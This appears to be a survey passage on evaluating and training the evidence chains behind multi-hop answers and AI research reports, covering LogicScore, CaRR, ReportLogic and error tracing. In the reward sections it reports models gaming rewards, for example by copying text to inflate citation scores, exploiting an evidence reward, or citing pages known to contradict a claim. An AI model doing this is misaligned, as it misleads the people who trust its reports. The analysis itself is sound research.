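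It is less clear whether LogicScore's search would catch GPT-4o's break, because that depends on how the language model extracts a triple from the last statement, which says that DLR has a Lander Control Center in Cologne. If it extracts (Lander Control Center, located in, Cologne), the bridge is the control centre, and the search fails because no other statement mentions it. If it extracts (DLR, has a control centre in, Cologne), the bridge is DLR, and the search can go from DLR to the German Aerospace Center and on to Walter, who trained there. Both triples are faithful to the sentence, but the second gives the broken answer a Completeness of 1.

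The question has no fixed answer because Walter has had several employers. According to his Technical University of Munich profile, *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Walter*, he ran a satellite image database project for the German Aerospace Center from 1994 to 1998. He then moved to an IBM laboratory in Böblingen and became head of the university's astronautics chair in 2003. He has been an emeritus professor since March 2023. The gold answer, Cologne, is therefore right only for an earlier part of his career. Claude's chain is connected, but it gives the German Aerospace Center as his employer without a date. A model that reasoned correctly from his university post to Munich would get 0 for Completeness.

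### Sound chains that end at the wrong label

Another question asks for the record label of the band that performed *Pythons*. Qwen3-8B stated that *Pythons* is Surfer Blood's second album, released by Sire Records in June 2013. The gold answer is Kanine Records, and Yan and colleagues classed the model's response as deviated.

Surfer Blood released an EP on Kanine in 2011, moved to Sire for *Pythons* in 2013, and later returned to Kanine. The question doesn't specify a period. Sire is a defensible answer for 2013, although a strict reader could object that Qwen gave the album's label instead of the band's. The statements lead to Sire without a gap, but none of them contains the word "Kanine", so LogicScore's search cannot begin, and the metric treats a dispute about the gold answer as a failure of logic.

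### Paths that are not arguments

As described, the search checks whether two statements mention the same entity and ignores what they say about it. One of the paper's own examples shows the danger. The question asks for the child of the performer of *Victim of Romance*, and the gold answer is Chynna Phillips. Llama 3.1 70B gave these facts, among others:

- *Victim of Romance* is an album by Michelle Phillips.
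- Wilson Phillips consists of Carnie Wilson, Wendy Wilson and Chynna Phillips.
- Carnie and Wendy Wilson are the daughters of John and Michelle Phillips.

The third statement is false, since Chynna is the daughter of John and Michelle Phillips, and Carnie and Wendy are Brian Wilson's daughters. Even if it were true, the answer would make Carnie and Wendy the performer's children and would not identify Chynna's parents. But a search for shared names can go from Chynna Phillips to Wilson Phillips, then to Carnie Wilson, then to Michelle Phillips and her album, so the rule Yan and colleagues published for joining statements would accept every link. They did class the answer as faulty, so that label must have depended on more than names.

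They labelled this answer circular, and they gave the same label to GPT-4o's answer to a question about the deepest part of the ocean next to the state where Main Street Station is located. GPT-4o placed the station in Richmond, Virginia, and named the Milwaukee Deep, which is in the Puerto Rico Trench. The backward search went from the Milwaukee Deep to the trench, then to the Atlantic, and back to the Milwaukee Deep. In logic, a circular argument assumes its own conclusion, which GPT-4o's did not. The fault in the shortened text they print is that no statement connects Virginia with the Atlantic. Gemini-3-Pro's answer to the same question stated that connection in one sentence and scored 1.0 on both local metrics.

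The search can also miss a real connection if an entity has more than one name. One convoluted MuSiQue question asks, in effect, what SEAL stands for in the navy that operated USS Peril. Qwen3-235B's answer was that the United States Navy operated the ship, that the Navy SEALs are a special operations force, and that SEAL stands for Sea, Air, and Land. Yan and colleagues called the move to the SEALs an unjustified leap and labelled the chain broken. Most readers would understand that the Navy SEALs belong to the United States Navy, but a program that compared the names literally would not match them. A more lenient matching rule would find this path but might merge different entities with similar names.

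### Agreement with people and between models

Yan and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments on 100 randomly chosen instances. For Completeness and Determinateness, they used the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{answers that both the humans and the evaluator pass}}{\text{answers that at least one of them passes}}$$

The averages over the three collections were 0.94 for Completeness and 0.92 for Determinateness. For Essentiality, the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.91. The annotators also judged the conversion into propositions correct 96.75% of the time.

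The Jaccard index leaves out answers that both the humans and the evaluator fail, and it can be high even when the evaluator detects no failures. If the humans pass 92 of 100 answers and the evaluator passes all 100, the index is 0.92, although the evaluator has missed all eight failures. Strong models pass Determinateness about nine times out of ten, so if such models wrote most of the 100 answers, a result of 0.92 is close to what an evaluator would get by passing every answer.

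The result for Completeness is better evidence. On MuSiQue, even the best models fail more than a third of the time, so approving every answer would produce an index of at most about 0.64. The reported index is 0.91. However, the annotators applied nearly the same test as the program, so their agreement suggests that the program applies the test correctly. It does not show that passing the test makes an argument valid, or that failing it makes an answer bad. The correlation for Essentiality is also partly a by-product of Completeness, because the annotators and the program both give 0 to every answer they agree is broken.

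Yan and colleagues also replaced their evaluator models with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 for Completeness and from 0.91 to 0.94 for Determinateness. Their conclusion that the scores do not depend on the choice of evaluator is too strong for Completeness. If about 59% of answers pass, two evaluators with a kappa of 0.75 disagree on about 12% of all answers. Some of those disagreements cancel out in an average, but the rest could affect comparisons between models, because the seven proprietary models' scores on MuSiQue span only eight points. The evaluators in this comparison also all come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

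The January version gives two accounts of which model judged the answers. The table on evaluator agreement lists GPT-4o-mini as the original judge of Completeness and Essentiality, and o4-mini as the judge of Determinateness. According to an appendix, each model instead judged the Completeness and Determinateness of its own answers, with o4-mini replacing models that could not write a short answer. If the appendix is right, the 3.82% Completeness of Llama 3.2 1B on MuSiQue could reflect the small model's inability to extract triples as much as the quality of its answers. A model judging itself could also fill a gap in its answer with the same knowledge that led it to skip the step. The useful-share calculation would then be only approximate, because it would combine two scores from different judges.

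This uncertainty also affects the results for models trained to cite. SelfCite had higher Completeness than Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model without that training, by 12 points on HotpotQA, 7 on MuSiQue and 6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Yan and colleagues note the HotpotQA lead, but on MuSiQue they compare SelfCite only with much larger models. They take its sharp drop there as a hint that citation training mostly improves the surface form of reasoning. However, if the same evaluator judged both models, SelfCite still leads the equally sized Llama on MuSiQue.

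Repeating the evaluation three times on GPT-4o's MuSiQue answers produced standard deviations of at most half a point. The answers stayed the same, so this measures variation in the judging, not how much the scores would change if GPT-4o wrote new answers. With roughly 2,000 questions in each collection, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of about one point to Completeness. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore not meaningful, but the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B is far too large to be due to chance.

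### How the claims changed between versions

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues wrote that their work "establishes a robust standard for logical evaluation". They also suggested that Essentiality was low because models add redundant premises to bolster their confidence. The experiments did not measure confidence, and the instruction to write many short sentences is a simpler explanation for some of the extra statements.

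In a later version, Yan and colleagues renamed Conciseness as Essentiality but kept the phrase "robust standard" and the contrast between 92.85% and 35.11%. They also added the causal claim that evaluation focused on factual accuracy "drives models to force unnatural connections". They didn't test this claim, since they only graded answers from existing models. A test would require training or selecting models under different evaluation methods and comparing their answers.

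In the more cautious July 2026 revision, Yan and colleagues accept that Essentiality does not measure redundancy alone, which weakens the earlier interpretation of the 35.11% figure as a sign of padding. Some figures still don't match. The revision reports 481 faulty Gemini-3-Pro answers on HotpotQA, but a Completeness of 78.65% on 1,939 questions implies about 414.

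## Rewarding connected evidence in training

A score that overlooks missing steps can do more damage as a training target than as a grade. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Under a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update depends on how an answer's reward $R_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

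$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The intact Top Gun answer and the version without the middle step both end with Warner Music Group, so both earn 1 and the update doesn't reinforce one over the other. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that this reward reinforces a lucky guess as much as an answer based on evidence. However, the models in that study answered too early even before such training, despite instructions to wait for the evidence, so the reward is not the only cause.

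Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how outcome-only training affects written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks such as geometry and matrix manipulation. They then deleted the answer from the model's reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out twice, once with the question in view and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Directly rewarding reasoning that was sufficient and influenced the model's answer reversed these declines without lowering accuracy. The researchers did not test reasoning from cited sources, and they note that reasoning can pass their test with steps missing.

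Citation rewards have a different weakness. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports, with citation quality as one of several rewards. They warn that a model can maximise citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, and they use extra grading criteria to discourage this. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts their citation reward, which combines precision and recall for each claim and, like LongCite, exempts uncited reasoning steps. The Top Gun answer without its middle step could therefore earn the maximum citation reward, and only the other parts of the reward could penalise the missing step.

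### How CaRR scores an answer

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, published a reward in January 2026 that depends on whether the evidence connects. Their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) are for deep search agents, which are models that search the web and open pages over many rounds before answering. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, with placeholders for the hidden entities that the agent has to find. For the Top Gun question, these would be:

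- E1 played guitar on the Top Gun theme.
- E1 recorded for E2.
- E0 owns E2.

E0 is the final answer. After the agent responds, scoring takes three steps:

1. An evaluator model looks in the response for an explicit name for each placeholder. A statement with an unnamed entity drops out.
2. The evaluator puts the names into the remaining statements and checks each one against the text of all the cited pages. Statements without full support drop out.
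3. A program draws a graph that joins each supported statement to the entities in it. Starting from the agent's own final answer, it keeps every statement it can reach.

The reward is

$$R_{\text{chain}} = \frac{\text{number of connected statements}}{\text{number of statements in the question}}$$

The search resembles LogicScore's, but LogicScore starts from the gold answer and looks for a path through the response's own statements.

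Suppose an agent names Stevens, Warner Bros. Records and Warner Music Group, but none of its cited pages says who Stevens recorded for:

| Statement | Entities named? | Supported? | Connected to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens played guitar on the Top Gun theme | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Warner Music Group owns Warner Bros. Records | Yes | Yes | Yes |

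The reward is 1/3. The first statement is true and supported, but it adds nothing to the reward because the statement that would have connected it to the company has dropped out. A reward for support alone would have been 2/3.

CaRR's training algorithm, C-GRPO, combines this score with the outcome reward $O_i$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\, O_i\,\frac{R_{\text{chain},i}}{\text{highest } R_{\text{chain}} \text{ in the group}}$$

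Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3 and sampled eight responses per question. If four responses had complete chains, four had the fault in the table, and all eight had the right final answer, the outcome reward would be 1 for each and the model would learn nothing from them. Under C-GRPO, the complete chains would get 1.0 and the others 0.8. The mean would be 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.1, so $A_i$ would be +1 for the complete chains and −1 for the rest, the same values that the outcome reward would produce for four right and four wrong answers. But because the formula divides by the group's highest score, a broken chain can still get 1.0 if no response in the group did better.

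CaRR connects the statements in the question, which may differ from those in the response. A response that leaves out the sentence about Stevens's label still mentions all three entities. The evaluator's instructions allow only names that the response gives explicitly, so a strict evaluator would leave E2 blank. Only the statement about the guitarist would then remain, unconnected, and the reward would be 0. A lenient evaluator might fill in Warner Bros. Records. The reward would then be 1 if a cited page named Stevens's label, even though the response doesn't tell the reader who Stevens recorded for.

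Irrelevant facts don't affect the chain score, because its denominator comes from the question. CaRR therefore gives the model no incentive to add or remove them.

### Results of training with CaRR

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 832 search records from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning with 2,234 questions that a program built from random paths through a knowledge graph. The baseline used GRPO with the outcome reward alone. During reinforcement learning, an agent could use up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, and longer attempts received a reward of 0.

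These are the percentages of final answers that the 30B model got right on four benchmarks for search agents. BrowseComp questions have short factual answers that take a long search to find.

| Training | BrowseComp, 64k tokens | BrowseComp, 128k | BrowseComp-ZH, 128k | xbench-DS, 128k | GAIA, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
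| Then C-GRPO | 17.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

With 128,000 tokens, the model trained with C-GRPO scored 24.8 on BrowseComp, while the model trained on the outcome reward alone scored 18.9, slightly worse than before training. At the training length, C-GRPO led by only 1.9 points. The lead may have grown because outcome-only training taught the agent to stop early, so it gained little from the extra tokens. The number of searches and page visits fell during outcome-only training, whereas under C-GRPO it fell at first and then kept rising.

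One training question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that funds three health organisations and lead through a hospital, a city, a bus station and a highway to the road. The outcome-trained agent identified the road from the last few clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", with a citation for each fact it gave. Its reasoning raised Ottawa and St. Paul as possible cities, but its response never named the city, the hospital or the charity. The C-GRPO agent identified Kingston, the Hotel-Dieu Hospital and the foundation that supports the hospital.

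Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements passed each check on the BrowseComp questions that all three agents solved. These questions averaged 10.1 statements.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements with all entities named | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

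Outcome-only training lowered every count and C-GRPO raised them all, but about half of the statements were still unconnected after C-GRPO. The share of supported statements that were connected (the last column divided by the one before it) was 73%, 75% and 79%. Outcome-only training therefore made the agents present less evidence without making it less connected, and most of C-GRPO's advantage came from supporting more statements. The comparison favours C-GRPO because it uses the same checks that C-GRPO rewards.

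The best evidence for the connectivity check is that scores fell on all four benchmarks when it was removed. The 4B model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1, close to the 14.7 it reached with the outcome reward alone. On the other three benchmarks, removing the check erased roughly half to two-thirds of C-GRPO's gain. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents learned to name entities that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with the answer, though they don't report how often. A two-point difference on one benchmark could be chance, since setting α to 0.1 produced a BrowseComp score of 13.0, lower than with no chain reward, but a fall on all four is less likely to be.

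Extending the chain reward to wrong answers lowered the BrowseComp score to 13.3. Early in training, when few answers were correct, this reinforced wrong answers with well-connected evidence.

Higher benchmark scores don't establish that the chains improved, because the benchmarks grade only the final answer and C-GRPO also made agents search more. In a BrowseComp example that Zhang and colleagues describe as completely solved, one clue says a spy blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The page the agent cited says an old acquaintance recognised him. In its reasoning, the agent noted the discrepancy, but it cited the page anyway and got the final answer right.

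### Where the method applies, and how far to trust its judge

CaRR needs questions that state what the agent has to establish. The generated training questions do, so a language model can split them into hops without the answer. A request such as "Was the merger a good idea?" has no fixed list of hops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but report that the trained agents also wrote better research reports. The 30B model scored 42.0 on a report-writing benchmark after C-GRPO and 39.3 after outcome-only training.

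The evaluator model can also be wrong. In a manual check of 10 responses, it got 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 support judgments right. If its support errors were independent and as common on supported statements as overall, it would approve every statement in a perfect ten-statement response only about 61% of the time ($0.951^{10}$). A mistake about a bridge also disconnects every statement that depends on it.

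Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that such strictness can hurt. They trained models on medical, writing and legal tasks, where some grading criteria make sense only if others are met. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 on average when training ignored these dependencies, 64.0 when a failed prerequisite cancelled the credit for criteria that depended on it, and 72.6 when that credit was reduced in proportion to doubt about the prerequisite. These tasks didn't involve chains of cited facts, but a softer connectivity check would be worth testing in CaRR.

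An independent comparison did not reproduce CaRR's advantage. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 30B model on 2,600 questions of their own. C-GRPO scored 18.3 on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9 for the outcome reward, and 23.6 overall on three benchmarks, compared with 24.1. Outcome-only training had raised BrowseComp accuracy from 11.1 to 18.9, so it may have done less harm for C-GRPO to correct. About 40% of the questions had only one hidden entity, which leaves few hops to skip. Xu and colleagues also used C-GRPO as a baseline for their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the six-point lead would carry over to other training data.

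### Other ways to reward evidence or block shortcuts

Xu and colleagues' method rewards the searches that found the evidence. It checks which cited pages support a required entity or relation, traces each page to the search that first returned it, and gives that search a slightly larger reward if the final answer was right or a slightly smaller penalty if it was wrong. Adding this to the outcome reward raised BrowseComp accuracy from 18.9 to 20.9, and adding it to C-GRPO raised accuracy from 18.3 to 20.5. But the method rewards each relation separately and doesn't require the relations to form a path to the answer.

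In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) reward agents for using what they retrieve. They first found that Search-R1, an agent trained only on final answers, used search results properly in its reasoning in just 56% of cases on HotpotQA. Adding a small reward for doing so raised the average score for use of evidence across seven question sets from 0.608 to 0.697, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the reward applied from the start of training, the evidence score rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues think the model was exploiting the reward. They also tried rewarding answers that follow from the agent's last piece of reasoning, but they tested this by checking whether the answer's words appeared there. Reasoning that mentioned Warner Music Group would pass even if it didn't connect the company to Stevens.

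*CoEvoKG* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a whole chain. It scores the path of entities that an agent searched, using the geometric mean of the support for each hop. If two hops had support of 1 and the third 0.01, the ordinary average would be 0.67, but the geometric mean would be 0.22. However, the score applies to the agent's search, and the response can still leave out a hop that the search covered.

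Developers can also remove shortcuts from the training questions, much as the builders of MuSiQue did for a benchmark. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, examined an earlier system in which one model writes questions for another to answer. More than 80% of its supposedly multi-hop questions came from a model that had done no search, and most of the answers were already in the starting passage. Their replacement rewards the question writer according to

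$$g = \ell(\text{all passages}) - \max_{b}\,\ell(b)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the correct answer, and *b* ranges over shortcuts such as no passage, one passage alone or the results of a single search. The writer earns this reward only if *g* is positive. For the Top Gun question, the passages on the guitarist, his label and its owner would together have to make "Warner Music Group" more likely than any shortcut did. Across five models, accuracy on multi-hop questions was 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than with the earlier system. The model that answers the questions still earns its reward for the final answer alone.

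## Research reports, where conclusions rest on many sources

Deep research systems are AI programs that search the web, read many pages and write a long report with citations. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), their main difficulty is reconciling and organising sources, not finding a single obscure fact. A question such as "Should our city buy electric buses?" has no gold answer to compare with the report's conclusion. The recommendation can also depend on separate arguments about costs, grants and engineering. A sentence on page nine may rest on a finding from page two, and the report may cite the source for that finding only on page two.

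### Three good citations and a bad recommendation

Suppose a report for a city council contains these findings in three different sections, each with a citation that fully supports it:

- In a two-year trial in a flat coastal town, electric buses cost 30% less per kilometre to run than diesel buses.
- The national government pays half the purchase price of an electric bus.
- Passenger numbers rose in five cities after they bought electric buses.

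The report then recommends replacing the whole diesel fleet next year to save money and attract passengers. Attribution precision is 1.0, but the findings don't justify the recommendation. The council's city may be hilly, the savings may not cover the other half of the price, and the five cities may have cut fares in the same year.

*DeepFact* (2026) names several faults of this kind. Causal projection means inferring a cause from a correlation, as the bus report does with passenger numbers. Single-study certainty means drawing a general claim from one small study. Cross-study conflation means blending results from different studies, for example by ranking two methods that nobody has compared directly. Cherry-picked synthesis means leaving out stronger opposing evidence.

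Omitted evidence matters more here than in a strict chain of facts, because a new fact can undo a recommendation but not a valid derivation. If the bus depot has only enough power to charge ten buses, the plan fails even though all three findings are still true. An evaluator who reads only the report and its cited sources may never learn about the power limit.

### Following an argument that branches

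LogicScore and CaRR both start from a final answer and look for statements that connect to it. Much of this procedure also works for a report. A program can start from the report's recommendation, trace the statements offered to support it, discard those that their sources don't support, and flag any that don't lead to the recommendation. It can also detect circular support.

The test for success has to change, because a recommendation may need several premises together. Write *P* → *c* for an inference from a set of premises *P* to a claim *c*. A claim is established if its own citation supports it, or if

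$$\exists\,(P \to c)\;\; \forall p \in P:\; p \text{ is established}$$

A path search succeeds if any premise in *P* is established, whereas this rule requires all of them to be. Suppose the recommendation needs the savings to hold on hilly routes, the grant to be available and the depot to have enough power. A path search would succeed on the cited statement about the grant alone, even though the recommendation still lacks the other two premises. *EviGraph* (2026), a system for automated research, requires each claim it keeps to have at least one complete chain of evidence with no weak link. This requirement blocks claims with no backing, but by itself it would not reveal that a second necessary chain is missing.

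Someone also has to list the premises. The wording of a multi-hop question largely does this, but the question about buses does not.

Shared names are an even weaker guide here than in short answers, since all three findings mention electric buses. The reasoning depends on the warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the general statement that permits the step from evidence to claim. Here it might be "running costs in a flat town are a good guide to running costs in this city". *GroundWork* (2026) represents evidence, warrants, claims and rebuttals as separate parts of an argument graph, in which a rebuttal can challenge a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. The hills are grounds for rebutting the inference from the trial, and the depot's power supply is grounds for rebutting the recommendation itself.

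Language models are not ideal for checking the structure of such graphs. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that a model caught nearly all structural defects, including circular support, but also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes judged identical graphs differently. They recommend running exact programs first. These programs can't determine whether a flat town is a good guide to a hilly one, so a model or a person still has to judge the warrants.

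### ReportLogic

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark, defines logical quality by whether a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's argument. It divides logical quality into three levels with eight dimensions. The last column gives agreement among human annotators as Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's.

| Level | Dimension | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
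| Whole report | A clear position that answers the question | 0.71 |
| Whole report | Sections that contribute to that position | 0.72 |
| Whole report | Definitions and figures that fit together | 0.42 |
| Flow of ideas | New concepts introduced before use | 0.76 |
| Flow of ideas | Each step connected to the last | 0.68 |
| Claims and support | Sufficient, relevant evidence | 0.78 |
| Claims and support | Explicit warrants and sound causal claims | 0.73 |
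| Claims and support | Limits and counterarguments | 0.74 |

Four models wrote the reports, on questions from existing research benchmarks, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Three trained annotators compared 1,572 pairs of reports, and the majority verdict became the label. For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had written a checklist of what to compare and where to look. Annotator agreement on the overall verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.37 without criteria, 0.67 with fixed definitions of the eight dimensions and 0.71 with the checklists. Most of the gain therefore came from defining the criteria. The checklists may also raise agreement simply by sending annotators to the same passages.

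Annotators agreed least about internal consistency, perhaps because they had to remember figures from distant sections. In one report on China's nine social strata, the second, third and fourth strata contain 1%, 10% and 45% of households, and the lowest four together contain about 25%. The fifth has about 80 million households, which is another 25% at the report's rate of 3.2 million per percentage point. These shares add up to 106% before counting the top stratum. Each figure could match its source, so the error is visible only when the figures are added together.

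Other faults depend on what the reader already knows. Zhao and colleagues criticise a market report for stating that growth in the biomedical industry raises demand for devices that break open cells, without explaining how. A laboratory manager might find the connection obvious, but an investor might need it explained.

To automate the comparisons, Zhao and colleagues trained LogicJudge, a version of Qwen3-30B, on verdicts that o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed on. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and stayed the same when the two reports swapped places.

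| Evaluator | Research benchmarks | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Best general model | 73.5% (Qwen3-Max) | 74.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.3% (GPT-5) |

LogicJudge's lead on research benchmarks is one pair out of 102. Its clearer advantage is consistency, since some general models did well on one set and badly on another. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 70.8% on Zhihu and 34.0% on Quora.

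Zhao and colleagues also damaged one aspect of a report at a time, for example by removing a warrant, and asked evaluators to compare it with the original. The reasoning model o3 was comparatively poor at penalising missing warrants and broken links between sentences. The researchers suggest that such models fill in the missing logic themselves. Padding a report with paraphrase was the most reliable way to make evaluators prefer it without improving its argument, and LogicJudge was also susceptible.

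LogicJudge then compared reports from 16 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 performed fairly consistently across the three sources of questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied more. The two Gemini models were relatively stronger on organisation and flow, and o3 and GPT-5 on claims and support. Modes with longer reasoning did not reliably improve the results. LogicJudge was trained on verdicts from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results may favour those models. The results are also win rates, which rank reports but don't measure how many have unjustified conclusions. *ReportLogic* doesn't compare these win rates with citation accuracy on the same reports, so it cannot show whether the two diverge.

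### Tracing mistakes through a research system

Mistakes in a report can begin long before the final draft. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces them through three open-source systems that divide the work among several AI agents. A searcher fetches and summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

An evaluator model compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. It checked for four faults: claims the material doesn't support (hallucinations), reliance on uncited material, missing citations and incomplete sets of citations.

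To find the citations that belong to a sentence, the evaluator first assigns the sentence to one of six classes:

- A: it has its own citation.
- B: its support is cited elsewhere in the same section or paragraph.
- C: its support is cited in an earlier section.
- D: it is a recap or describes the report's structure.
- E: it needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge.
- F: it makes a specific claim with no identifiable source.

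Class C matters most for long reports, because ALCE's recall score would be 0 for a sentence in that class. Under the instructions, a report's conclusions need evidence and do not belong in class E. However, an earlier filter applies LongCite's exemption for conclusions and inferences, so it could remove the bus recommendation before the evaluator tests it.

The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or excerpts with a mistake, from 20 research questions.

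| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: copied excerpts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, which writes the first draft | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Combining sources seems to be harder than summarizing one. Each of AI-Q's search summaries covers all the pages returned for a query, while the other two systems summarize each page separately. But the systems also use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining pages.

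Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator for AI-Q, 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. These shares may be too high, because the tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first agent with a mistake. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The evaluator's labels also matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

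One error passed through every stage of AI-Q. A search summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator reworded it more cautiously and kept the citations.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current research agents leave no trace that would let anyone reconstruct the reasoning from evidence to claims. With logs like those Hirsch and colleagues used, developers of open systems can at least find the note behind a sentence, but they still can't tell how the orchestrator weighed conflicting notes.

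### Citations and conclusions in the same reports

Few studies measure both citation accuracy and the soundness of conclusions in the same reports, and the closest ones use broader measures of quality. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores report quality and citations separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research system scored highest on comprehensiveness and averaged 111 supported citations per report, but its citation accuracy was well below Perplexity's.

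Hirsch and colleagues used the same quality score when they tried to improve AI-Q's citations on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, while quality stayed at 52.6. The gain in recall is not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points. We also can't tell from the unchanged quality score whether the reasoning changed.

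The choice of citation checker complicates any such comparison. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the measured share of unsupported citations in the same answers ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. They leave for future work a check of whether all the cited evidence, including contradictory evidence, together justifies a claim.

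*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) scored evidence and reasoning separately in 360 reports from nine systems. The evidence score covers the quality of sources and how well they support the claims, so it is broader than citation accuracy.

| System | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 86.1 | 74.8 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher | 76.6 | 70.2 |
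| Claude Research | 69.6 | 52.0 |
| MiniMax Agent | 60.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT Researcher | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 39.6 | 16.1 |

The two rankings are nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This counts against the idea that systems with good evidence generally reason badly. However, GPT-5.5 judged both dimensions and may have let one impression influence the other. Its preferences on evidence matched a human reviewer's on only 59% of 80 pairs, compared with 79% on reasoning. In a separate set of reports from seven systems, LongCat ranked first for insight, which combines reasoning and synthesis, but fourth for evidence. (Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat.)

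Wu and colleagues also made 40 reports worse, mainly by weakening the analysis, qualifications, synthesis or presentation, while keeping the facts and topics. Such changes should barely affect citation scores, though the study didn't measure those scores. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the evaluator, the full method recognised 32 of 40 improved versions as better, but only 19 of the 40 weakened ones as worse. Representing each report as a graph of claims and their support may not add much. When they replaced the graphs with summaries and left out the source checks, agreement with the human reviewer fell from 69 pairs to 67.

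Health research is unusual in offering reference conclusions. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the relevant studies on a medical question and write a conclusion. AI systems had to reach their own conclusions while a filter blocked the reviews. The researchers split each conclusion into facts and compared them with the review:

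$$\text{precision} = (\text{share supported}) \times (1 - \text{share contradicted})$$

If a conclusion has ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts two, its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Recall is the share of the reference conclusion's facts that the system covers.

On 268 questions, o3-deep-research had the highest F1 of the eight systems in the main test, at 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. Depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found synthesis failures in 18, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was. Six logs showed problems with search or source selection.

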